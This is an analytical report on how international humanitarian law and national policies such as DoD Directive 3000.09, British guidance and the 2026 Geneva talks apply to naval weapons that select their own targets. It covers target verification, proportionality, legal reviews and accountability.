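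- Verify: do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it.
- Weigh the harm: hold back if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Lawyers call this proportionality.
- Take precautions: choose weapons and methods that keep that harm as low as feasible.
- Cancel: stop or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

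"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study of weapons that pick their own targets, Sari (2026) recounts that the states drafting the treaty rejected wording that would have required attackers to "ensure" a target was military. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target, so an honest mistake after proper checks does not breach that duty.

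Shooting down a missile also counts as an attack, because Article 49(1) covers violence against the adversary "in offence or in defence". The frigate's crew therefore owe these duties during their ninety seconds, although far less is feasible in that time.

The duty to verify falls on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". Switzerland and Austria argued at the drafting conference that this could realistically mean only senior commanders. Britain's military manual now extends the duty to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative, as long as the soldier has some discretion in how to carry out the attack. Sari considers this the dominant view. That test covers the officer who approves a shot, and probably also the officer who wrote the Aegis statement that launched an interceptor while they were asleep. It is harder to apply to the engineers who set a missile's recognition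 threshold years earlier, because they had no particular attack in mind.

### Ships and the law of naval warfare

The drafters wrote most of these rules with civilians on land in mind. Under Article 49(3), the protocol's targeting rules apply to fighting at sea when it may affect civilians or civilian objects on land, and otherwise leave the law of naval warfare unchanged. On the usual reading, a missile fired at a ship in mid-ocean falls outside most of Article 57, which contains the duties to verify targets, take precautions and cancel attacks. Only the article's fourth paragraph, which requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, plainly applies. The United States, Iran and Israel have not ratified the protocol.

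Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, fills much of the gap and includes the duty to verify. For the details, navies turn to expert manuals, which are not themselves binding but carry weight as statements of customary law. The best known are the *San Remo Manual* (1994) and the *Newport Manual*, which the US Naval War College's law centre published in a second edition in 2025.

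The San Remo precautions cover people who execute an attack as well as those who plan or decide on it, so an officer who merely carries out an order to launch is included. The manual also applies its rules on telling targets apart to missiles that fly beyond the horizon. Its treatment of different ships shows how much a missile's seeker would need to know:

| Ship | When an attacker may target it | What a seeker would have to establish |
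|---|---|---|
| Enemy warship | At any time, unless it has surrendered | Its type, its navy and whether it has surrendered |
| Enemy merchant ship | Only if its conduct or use makes it a military objective, for instance carrying troops or sailing in convoy with enemy warships | What it carries and what it is doing |
| Neutral merchant ship | On narrower grounds, for instance if it is suspected of carrying contraband and clearly refuses to stop after a warning | Its flag, the warning and its response |
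| Hospital ship | Never while it keeps to its medical role; after misuse, only following a warning and as a last resort | Its status and the history of any misuse |

Seekers cannot recognize much of what is in the right-hand column. The merchant ships the frigate is escorting are lawful targets for its enemy because they sail in its convoy. If one leaves the convoy and sails home empty, it may regain its protection, but it looks the same to a radar or an infrared camera. Hospital ships are white with dark red crosses, which a lookout can see through binoculars but a radar seeker cannot detect. States must announce a military hospital ship's name and description at least ten days before using it, so attack planners can look for it and put a no-attack zone around its position.

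### The four parts of verification

Sari's central argument is that verification involves four separate tasks. The attacker has to gather information about the object, assess how reliable that information is, decide whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one the information describes. He calls the last task individuation, which means fixing on one particular object.

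The last part cannot happen until there is a particular object. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. Sari finds support for this in the treaty's wording, which refers to "the objectives to be attacked", and in war crimes cases. When the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried a general over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the defence suggested that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In another case, the appeals judges refused to accept that the kind of zone in which attacks took place made them lawful.

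If Sari is right, nobody can fully meet the duty when they activate a weapon that selects its own target. The operator can decide which category of object is a lawful target, but the weapon still has to identify which object belongs to that category.

The argument is a little weaker at sea than on land. The San Remo precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to ensure that "attacks are limited to military objectives", which refers less clearly to one particular object. But Sari reads the *Newport Manual* as also focusing on the specific target, and the rule would do very little to protect merchant crews if attackers only had to show that warships in general are lawful targets.

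The table below shows roughly which duties fall at each stage of the engagement chain. The first four rows follow Sari's account of dynamic targeting, the compressed procedure for targets that turn up too late for the planned one. The last two follow from the duty to cancel an attack and from treating a second shot as a new use of force.

| Stage | Duty | On the frigate |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Start gathering information | The radar picks up an echo |
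| Fix | Gather what shows the object's nature | The crew checks speed, height and the friend-or-foe reply |
| Track | Keep hold of the individual object | The label stays with the right echo |
| Target | Decide its legal status; weigh the harm; choose the weapon | An officer approves the shot, or a rule does |
| Engage | Cancel if the facts change | The crew stops the launch or aborts the interceptor |
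| Assess | Check again before another shot | The crew confirms that the missile is still flying |

The table has no separate row for assessing reliability. In planned targeting, staff test the intelligence in a separate quality-control step, but Sari does not assign that task to any particular step of the compressed sequence. The shootdowns suggest that this task is the most likely to be skipped. The Patriot crew in 2003 and the crew of the Gettysburg both treated a missing friend-or-foe reply as evidence about the aircraft, when equipment had failed.

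States also differ on how sure an attacker must be. Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. In the earlier example, a track flagged by the radar's classifier alone was a missile 9% of the time and would fail Norway's test, while one flagged by two independent sensors was a missile 91% of the time and would pass. Sari thinks the threshold should not be fixed, but should depend on the military advantage and the risk that a misidentification would create. A crew with a probable missile seconds away could then act on weaker evidence than a crew choosing to attack a ship 200 kilometres away.

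### Harpy and SPICE-250

Sari tests his argument on two Israeli weapons, relying mostly on their makers' descriptions. Harpy flies to an area chosen in advance, circles, and searches for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. If the radar switches off before impact, Harpy breaks off the attack.

SPICE-250 is a guided bomb from Rafael that recognises targets with a camera and deep learning. The pilot normally picks the type of target and assigns a target to each bomb. Rafael says the user's policy determines what a bomb may do if it cannot find its target, and has mentioned automatic selection of a second target as a possible later addition. Sari goes further and imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for two kinds of vehicle whose positions nobody knows, ranks those it finds and attacks them.

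| Part of verification | Harpy | Sari's version of SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library; the weapon listens | People build the target profiles; the weapon searches by camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set how close a match must be; the weapon applies the standard | The same, but the match is to learned visual features |
| Deciding legal status | People, before launch | People, before launch |
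| Fixing on the individual object | The weapon | The weapon, which also ranks objects and tracks the one it picks |

In both cases, a person has decided what kind of thing is a lawful target, and the weapon takes over the final step. Sari thinks the part Harpy takes over is modest because the signal it detects is also what makes the object a target, and because it strikes as soon as the target is confirmed, so it does not have to track one object among several over time.

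The second weapon recognises vehicles by learned features that correlate with being a launcher or a gun, so its choice of target is only as reliable as that correlation. It also has to keep tracking the right vehicle between detection and impact. If it could adjust its own profiles or thresholds, it would begin to change the legal category as well as apply it. Rafael describes learning that happens before the strike, so this last concern is about a possible design rather than a documented feature.

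Sari is probably too lenient about Harpy, at least for use near ships, because two navies may operate the same radar. On land, a radar's signal can identify it as hostile without showing that it stands beside a clinic.

An anti-ship missile with an image recogniser is closer to the second weapon. If the crew has verified one warship and the missile may attack nothing else, a person has chosen the target and the missile only has to find it again. If the missile may attack any ship of a class, its seeker performs the final part of verification.

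### Can a machine's check count?

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in 2025, gives a stricter reading, under which people must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that decision to a machine, though machines may do technical tasks. Since nobody intervenes after activation, users must make this assessment beforehand. It must cover every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and time it is active, including any reasonably foreseeable change in circumstances.

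Sari raises two objections. First, the line between technical and legal tasks is unclear, because a machine that matches sensor data to a profile at a set level of confidence is already doing part of verification. Second, when users activate a weapon that selects its own targets, they have no particular object to assess. Anyone who insists that only humans may make the legal assessment must then conclude that such weapons are always unlawful. Some scholars accept this, but the ICRC does not, so Sari concludes that the ICRC should give up the blanket ban on delegation.

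The second objection is strong but does not cover every case. Suppose a patrol aircraft has just searched a patch of sea and found two enemy destroyers and nothing else. A crew that launches a missile into that area has in effect verified both ships, so it hardly matters which one the missile selects. The ICRC's proposed limits on targets, area, duration and civilian presence would restrict these weapons to roughly this kind of situation. But if even one trawler enters the area, only the missile's own matching protects it, and it seems artificial to treat that matching as a technical detail outside the legal duty.

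Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, goes further than Sari. He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. He thinks a weapon might one day do the analysis as well as a person or better, and that the question is whether it can select and attack targets lawfully. This reading fits the text reasonably well, since the duties to cancel and to take precautions concern what must happen. It fits less well with the words "those who plan or decide", which could only have meant people when the article was drafted.

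The United States keeps the duties with people but does not require them to foresee each strike. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* (2023) treats distinction and proportionality as obligations on people, not weapons, so a weapon never has to make a legal determination, even if its software makes factual ones. Commanders must believe in good faith, based on more than speculation, that the target is lawful. The first feasible precaution the manual lists is reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information. Under a July 2023 revision, commanders must also presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The label "unidentified assumed hostile", which the Vincennes's crew used in 1988, is hard to reconcile with that presumption.

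William Boothby, a British specialist in weapons law whom Sari cites at length, takes a position between these. He reads Article 57 as neutral on whether a human or a machine takes the precautions. In his view, if a weapon decides what to attack and no person could ensure compliance beforehand, the weapon itself must make the necessary determinations. But he has doubted that machines will be able to do this in the foreseeable future, except in unusual areas with no civilians. If a crewed mission can meet the duty to verify and an autonomous one cannot, he would require the crewed mission.

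### An incoming missile over open sea

If the frigate is alone in mid-ocean, far from any air route, with its defences on automatic, it may fire at an incoming missile under all these readings. A missile is a military objective by nature, the ICRC's term for things whose military character barely depends on circumstances. The missile carries no one, and no civilians are near enough to be hurt. The captain can foresee the possible strikes, as the ICRC requires, and has good grounds for the belief required under the US manual. This is also the sort of empty battle space Boothby had in mind.

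The ICRC's and Jensen's readings differ when airliners may be overhead. Under the ICRC's reading, the captain should have foreseen the airliners when activating the system, and either narrowed the firing zone or left automatic mode off. Jensen's approach depends mainly on whether the software can tell an airliner from a missile. Phalanx would do badly at this in crowded airspace, because its three checks concern only how an object moves.

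Sari argues that if people can feasibly verify a target, and can do so more reliably than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires them to take part, other things being equal. Whether they must take part therefore depends partly on how much time they have. The officer had about 38 seconds against the missile flying at 300 metres a second, so a human check was feasible. There was no time against the one flying at 900 metres a second, so the law would allow the machine to act without a human check, provided it verified the target well enough. A navy that left automatic mode on against slow drones in busy airspace, with minutes to spare, would have trouble defending that choice.

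The duty to do everything feasible to check a target is better understood as beginning with planning. Otherwise, a navy could argue that its poor displays make human checks unnecessary, because an officer who sees only a hostile symbol adds little reliability. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the tribunal's prosecutor concluded that commanders must set up effective systems for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the technical means available to identify targets. On that view, a navy has not done everything feasible if it could have shown its officers the altitude and chose not to.

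### A warship among merchant ships

In the second case, the frigate itself attacks a warship 200 kilometres away that is surrounded by merchant ships. The warship is a military objective by nature, and the ICRC lists warships among the targets that autonomous weapons already attack. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people directly would not cover an anti-ship missile, although a hit may kill much of the crew.

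The ICRC regards activating a weapon against military vehicles as an indiscriminate attack when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. The same reasoning applies to merchant ships near a naval target. In the earlier example of a busy strait with 31 other vessels, even the strict recogniser would accept at least one of them as the target 79% of the time. Under the ICRC's reading, a crew probably could not lawfully launch into that strait unless the missile had a much smaller search area or a fresh position for the target.

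The American reading depends on what the crew expects. In a 2025 paper for the treaty talks, the United States wrote that an operator who fires a missile that locks on after launch generally anticipates that it will find the intended target. In the example, a missile sent a new position at 60 kilometres hit the chosen warship 87% of the time, so that expectation is reasonable, though a commander would still have to justify the other 13%. With no update and no recogniser, the missile hit that warship 30% of the time, so a crew couldn't honestly expect it to find the target.

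For Boothby and Sari, the duty depends partly on what else the crew could have done. If a helicopter could have watched the warship until impact, or an operator could have checked the seeker's picture through a data link, letting the missile select the target may breach the duty even though the missile is fairly accurate. But a helicopter near an enemy warship may be shot down, and risk to one's own forces is a legitimate part of deciding what is feasible. Jensen's test would require evidence that the seeker verifies ships about as well as people do, and public trials have produced no such evidence for any of the missiles discussed earlier.

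The crew of a damaged warship might surrender during a missile's 11-minute flight by stopping the ship, hauling down its flag and starting to lower boats. The San Remo rules protect the ship from that moment. No public source describes a seeker that recognises surrender, so only a person with a view of the ship and a working link to the missile could apply the rule.

### Weighing harm before the target is known

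Proportionality is the hardest duty to settle early because the expected civilian harm and the military advantage both depend on where and when the weapon strikes. Attacking a warship alone at sea puts no civilians at risk, but attacking the same ship as it passes a ferry might endanger a thousand. Sinking a destroyer on its way to attack a convoy also brings a greater military advantage than sinking one under tow with dead engines.

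Harm to civilians is harder to judge when launching an anti-ship missile than when launching an interceptor, because the missile flies for longer. In 11 minutes, a warship moving at 15 metres a second and a ferry moving at 10 can close a gap of more than 16 kilometres, so a ferry that looked safely distant at launch may be beside the warship when the missile hits. During an interceptor's 11-second flight, an airliner at 250 metres a second moves less than 3 kilometres. An officer who approves the interceptor's launch can therefore judge the likely harm fairly well, but an officer who activated automatic fire three hours earlier can't.

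Sari argues that the proportionality rule applies only once there is a specific target, so the user of a weapon that selects its own target cannot finish the assessment in advance. The ICRC says the user must make the assessment in advance and include any reasonably foreseeable indirect harm. The two positions differ less in practice, because a planner can rule out the worst cases by choosing an empty area and a short search, though some of the judgement remains for the moment of attack.

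One of the three ways Sari sees to deal with what remains is for the weapon to return the question to a person. This requires the weapon to share what it senses, and it slows the attack. The operator would then have to check the surroundings as well as the ship in the 30 seconds they had to check the seeker's picture.

The second option is to automate the assessment. Software can count the vessels near a target and estimate the blast. Deciding whether five likely deaths are excessive for disabling a frigate is much harder to automate, since people disagree about this and no formula settles it. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI is not sophisticated enough to make such judgements. A navy could enter its own figure for acceptable deaths in advance, much as it sets the value of a ferry for assigning interceptors, but that figure would be a human judgement made without knowing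 the circumstances of the attack.

In the third option, the weapon breaks off its attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This requires less of the technology but makes the weapon less useful. Sari adds that it may be difficult to avoid every risk to civilian property. At sea, how often the weapon breaks off depends mainly on traffic. If other vessels are scattered at random, one per 100 square kilometres, the chance of finding at least one within a kilometre of the warship is about 3%. In a strait with ten times the traffic it is 27%, so the missile would break off more than a quarter of its attacks. Many commanders could accept losing 3% of attacks, and some might accept losing 27%.

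With defensive weapons, however, disengaging an interceptor may let a missile hit the ship. Disengaging to protect an airliner could result in the deaths of 200 sailors, and the software would then have made the judgement that this option is meant to avoid. For ship defence, the practical version is not to allow automatic fire in areas where protecting the ship is likely to endanger civilians.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

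Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews weapons under its own regulations. States rarely publish the results of their reviews, so a buyer usually has to ask the maker's government for them or carry out its own review. A buyer that has joined the protocol must carry out its own review in any case.

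Legal reviewers can establish whether a weapon can be used lawfully, and under what limits. They do this long before any attack, so they cannot verify a target or weigh harm in a particular strait. The ICRC considers a weapon unlawful in itself if its users cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, since they would in effect be firing blind. It is especially concerned about machine learning that lets a weapon's behaviour change after an attack has begun.

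A 2006 ICRC guide extends legal reviews to existing weapons if a modification alters their function. A new weights file for a learned component may do that, but reviewing each weekly file as a new weapon would be impractical. A workable compromise is for the review to set limits on error rates under named conditions, and for the navy to repeat the review if a new version exceeds those limits or the ship moves to waters the tests did not cover.

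Advisory software may go unreviewed. Sari treats decision-support systems as separate from weapons because they produce no physical effect themselves. But he also counts sensors and computing equipment as part of a weapon system if they directly enable the weapon to work. On that definition, a classifier that feeds an automatic launch rule belongs in the review of the whole system. A program like Startle, which alerts an officer, may fall outside that review even if the officer almost always agrees with the program. An assessor should ask whether the reviewers examined the identification software or only the missile.

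### Who answers for a wrongful strike

Under Article 91 of the protocol and customary law, a state is responsible for what members of its armed forces do, whichever mode the system was in. The draft text from the June 2026 treaty talks adds that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Enforcement is less certain. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, and the two settled in 1996, with the United States paying $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

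Individuals are much less likely to face punishment. The relevant war crimes require a wilful attack on civilians, or knowledge that an attack will cause excessive harm. An officer who sincerely believes an airliner is a missile meets neither condition. The Yugoslav tribunal treated recklessness as enough for a wilful attack, but the International Criminal Court's general rule requires intent and knowledge, so a reckless attack might be a crime before the tribunal but not before the ICC.

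If the last human act was approval, the approving officer decided on the attack and was required to make all feasible checks. Courts and inquiries judge this on the information reasonably available at the time. An officer who ignored an altitude reading on the console bears more responsibility than one whose screen never showed it. In the second case, they should look at whoever chose the display and the rules.

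A supervising officer may be at fault for failing to cancel an attack. The duty to cancel applies once it becomes apparent that something is wrong, which may not happen if the officer has only six seconds. In that case the officer is hard to blame, and the earlier decision to put the system in a mode that left six seconds matters more. An officer who gives no order after several minutes of warnings is much easier to blame.

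At activation, the legal question is what the person turning the system on should have foreseen. A captain who turns on automatic fire in an empty ocean and hits an aircraft that nobody could have expected has probably breached no legal duty, but one who does so under a busy airway may have launched an indiscriminate attack. The ordinary rule on command responsibility is little help here, because it covers superiors who knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent them. A missile is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Any case against the captain therefore has to rest on the decision to activate the system.

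The people who trained the classifier or set its threshold are the least exposed to legal liability, even if their mistake caused the strike, because they did not plan the attack. Domestic courts may also protect them. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed claims by relatives of the Flight 655 victims against both the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. A navy that wants its supplier to share the cost of a wrong identification should write that into the contract.

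## What governments require before such weapons are used

The law of armed conflict does not settle whether a machine may make the final check on a target. Some governments have therefore written their own rules for developing and fielding weapons that choose targets, and the parties to a 1980 weapons convention are trying to agree on common ones. Governments define "autonomous" differently, so the same anti-ship missile can count as autonomous under one government's rules but not under another's.

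### Directive 3000.09

The United States has the most detailed public rules. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. The 2023 version doesn't either. An officer who approves each shot may satisfy the directive, as may a captain who switched on automatic fire that morning. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, called the revision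 a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

The directive is vague because a single fixed rule would not suit both systems. An operator has time to approve each shot at a mortar bomb, but the frigate's crew has no time to approve one at a missile flying at 900 metres a second. As a result, a buyer cannot learn from a maker's claim of compliance at which stage a person decides.

The directive's definitions are more precise. Its definition of autonomous weapons matches SIPRI's, and both include systems that a supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular flotilla counts as a specific group, but a class of ship does not. A missile that may hit any of three ships the crew has identified is semi-autonomous, while one that may hit any ship of their class is autonomous.

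A missile sent after one ship is harder to classify. The directive counts weapons that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the chosen targets when it switches on, but it sets no minimum probability. In the earlier example, a missile that searched the full circle and accepted any ship as a target hit the chosen one only 30% of the time. A crew that had no data link and did not know the warship's heading could still argue that this was the highest probability it could achieve.

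The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first review and its acquisition chief for the second. Among other things, they must verify that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop the attack or request operator input. They also check that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

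The U.S. Department of Defense requires testing whether or not a weapon needs senior review. The tests must be realistic and include opponents who adapt. After the first operational tests, the weapon must be tested again whenever it is changed, to show that the change has not weakened critical safety features. But the department also wants engineers to be able to reprogram a weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the weapon gets a new weights file every week, engineers have only a few days to both retest it and make any corrections.

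A modified weapon needs a new review by senior officials only if its algorithms, targets, operating environment or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what they approved. Retraining alone might count as a substantial difference, so an assessor should ask who decided that the latest weights did not, and which tests they looked at.

### The exemption for ships and bases

Most automatic ship defences do not need the senior review. To qualify for this exemption, a weapon must have an operator supervising it, attack equipment rather than people, and provide local defence for a crewed platform or staffed installation by intercepting time-critical or saturation attacks. Phalanx clearly meets these conditions when it fires at an anti-ship missile.

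The exemption covers only the senior review, so the requirements for testing, training, legal review and human judgment still apply. Pentagon acquisition rules must also require a written record of why the weapon qualifies, before development and again before fielding, and a buyer can ask to see it.

The limits of the exemption are less clear. The directive does not define "time-critical". An attack by a single slow drone hardly seems time-critical, though thirty at once might count as a saturation attack. Commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside these conditions without approval, and a captain who leaves one in automatic mode all day against occasional slow drones may be breaking that rule. The directive also sets no distance for "local", which matters for interceptors that can reach beyond the horizon.

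Supervision looks like the weakest condition in practice. The U.S. Department of Defense defines a supervised weapon as one whose operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A supervisor can rarely stop the first mistaken shot, and a single missile hitting an airliner would be unacceptable damage. On a strict reading, a very fast automatic defence would meet the definition over empty ocean but not under a busy airway, where it would need the senior review.

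A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, and its wording does not limit them to countering time-critical or saturation attacks. As written, it therefore lets a gun on an uncrewed boat skip the senior review for a wider range of uses than a gun on a crewed frigate.

### American changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but public sources don't make clear whether a new version is in force, so a buyer should ask which version a weapon's reviewers used. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid update could put American and allied personnel at risk. He asked what would offset that risk if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing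 or reduced human judgment.

The Pentagon has also revised its targeting doctrine. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes the unpublished edition approved in April. A chapter on the future describes an expected shift from systems in which humans initiate actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

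A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This doesn't strictly conflict with the earlier statement, which was about the future, because the official was describing the present. But the official promised more than the directive requires, and the Pentagon can drop that promise without rewriting any policy.

A memo of 28 September is more immediately relevant to anyone buying defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of getting the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The memo does not change the rules on operational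 use. Reusing a sound review saves time, but if the earlier review covered a gun guarding a base, a buyer should check whether mounting it on a ship at sea counts as "the same use".

Suppliers may have less freedom to set their own limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. Anthropic had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

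### Britain, Russia and China

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024, calls for "appropriate human oversight", and the British policy paper *Ambitious, safe, responsible* calls for "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes both documents.

"Oversight" suggests that someone keeps watching, whereas a commander can exercise "judgment" entirely before the weapon is switched on. But "context-appropriate" is about as vague as the American "appropriate levels", and neither phrase specifies whether a frigate's captain must approve each shot.

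The bigger difference is how each policy determines which systems it covers. The American directive applies based on what a weapon does, so it covers a gun that runs on three hand-coded checks. Joint Service Publication 936 is about AI in defence generally, so it should apply to software that only gives advice, but it may contain little that applies to an old automatic gun with no learned component.

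An unofficial automatic transcript records Russia's and China's positions at a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Russian delegate called human control important but said states should choose its form. China supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept, but it did not specify which decisions need a person.

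### The text from Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. A group of government experts met formally for 30 days over three years to work on a text drafted by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch.

The draft of 5 June 2026, which Sari quotes, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons combined with technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of December 2025 has almost the same definition. Paragraph 12 of the June draft calls for human judgement and control suited to the context, which need not mean constant direct control.

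This requirement doesn't specify which functions people may hand over to a machine. One navy could read it as requiring an officer to check every track, while another could decide that turning the system on is enough. Austria warned the September meeting about "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law.

Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) cites a New York Times investigation into a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, in July. Operators had directed the drone towards the station, and its software then appears to have picked out what investigators believe were propane tanks. Under a text that does not specify which functions people must control, the strike could count either as human control suited to the context, because people chose the place, or as a machine choosing the target.

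There is still a decent case for leaving them open. Selecting a target is fairly easy for software when the only objects in range are incoming missiles, but very hard in a strait full of merchant ships. A list of permitted functions would treat both cases alike. Sari also argues that selection happens in stages, with people narrowing the field before the weapon makes the final choice, and that a definition should focus on how operator and machine divide the work. The drafters could address much of Austria's concern by specifying conditions, such as how much civilian traffic is present and how long the weapon may search, instead of functions.

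The experts adopted a later version of the text by consensus on 4 September. According to the chair, it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and users must be able to understand the weapon's expected effects. It also covers accountability and reducing risk throughout the weapon's life. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and does not require constant direct human control in every phase of use.

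Shortly before the adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood its definition. According to an automatically generated United Nations transcript, the definition depends on what a system can do, and the group did not adopt proposals to base it on a system's purpose or primary function. A particular formation picked out by the people carrying out an attack is a specific group of targets, but the definition covers a system that is given a class of targets and finds its own within that class.

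This matches the American directive on classes of target but not on intent. Under the American definition, a missile that could pick any warship by itself is semi-autonomous if the crew has assigned it to one, because the classification depends on how the crew means to use it. The chair's emphasis on capability suggests that the same missile would count as autonomous, although his remarks about chosen groups leave room for argument. Makers who call such a missile semi-autonomous should say whose definition they are using.

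### The November conference

The convention's review conference ran in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) sets out. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations.

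Negotiations had broad support but not the consensus that the rules required. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, including 66 parties to the convention, just over half of all parties. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. During the conference, the campaign counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty.

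The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, reports that the experts will work on it through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). It also reports that Russian objections over procedure led to cancelled meetings earlier in the week. In September, Russia had said that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that the weapons can reduce harm in war. An Associated Press report carried by WFTV says that Russia and the United States want fewer restrictions on developing them. American targeting doctrine cites adversaries' progress as a concern, which is consistent with that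 account.

Existing law already requires a navy to verify a target and weigh the harm, even without a new treaty. However, lawyers disagree about what those duties require when a machine picks the target. A treaty could settle that, which weakens the argument that existing law makes negotiating one unnecessary.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could take a more pessimistic view. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and she said the possibility was "still open". But the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and said states had missed an opportunity, Anews reports.

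Both judgements seem fair. Earlier mandates were only for "elements" of an instrument, so this one is a step forward. But the states that blocked binding rules in November can do so again in 2028. Campaigners have suggested moving to the General Assembly, where states can vote. A treaty negotiated there would not bind countries that refused to join it, which might include several of the main producers.

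### Three systems under four sets of rules

ICRC (2026) proposes that a future treaty go further than the September text by banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to military objectives by nature. A searching missile could then attack warships, but not a merchant ship that had become a lawful target by carrying troops. Its seeker would still have to distinguish warships from merchant ships, but it would not have to determine what a merchant ship was doing.

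| Rules | Ship's automatic defence | Anti-ship missile that searches | Software that only recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 version | Testing and legal review; no senior review if it meets the exemption | Two senior reviews if it may hit any ship of a class; none if it may hit only chosen ships | Covered if it is part of a weapon system |
| UK policy | Human oversight, at least where the system uses AI | Human involvement suited to the context | Human oversight |
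| September 2026 text, not binding | Appears to be covered; human judgement and control | Covered if it picks its own target within a class | Not covered |
| ICRC proposal | Allowed against missiles | Allowed against warships only | Not covered |

The last column has the fewest entries. The September text covers only systems that can engage a target, so it excludes software that recommends a target but leaves the engagement to somebody else.

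The American directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to identify targets, point them out to operators or rank them. A program that ranks threats inside a ship's combat system would therefore have to meet the directive's standards for testing and clear displays. The same program might not have to if it ran at a headquarters ashore, even if it sent its list to the same ship.

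That gap matters because so much targeting now happens in such software. The directive's senior review would not apply to Maven, for example, as a stand-alone tool. CSIS proposes treating the software that runs the kill chain as a weapon system in its own right.

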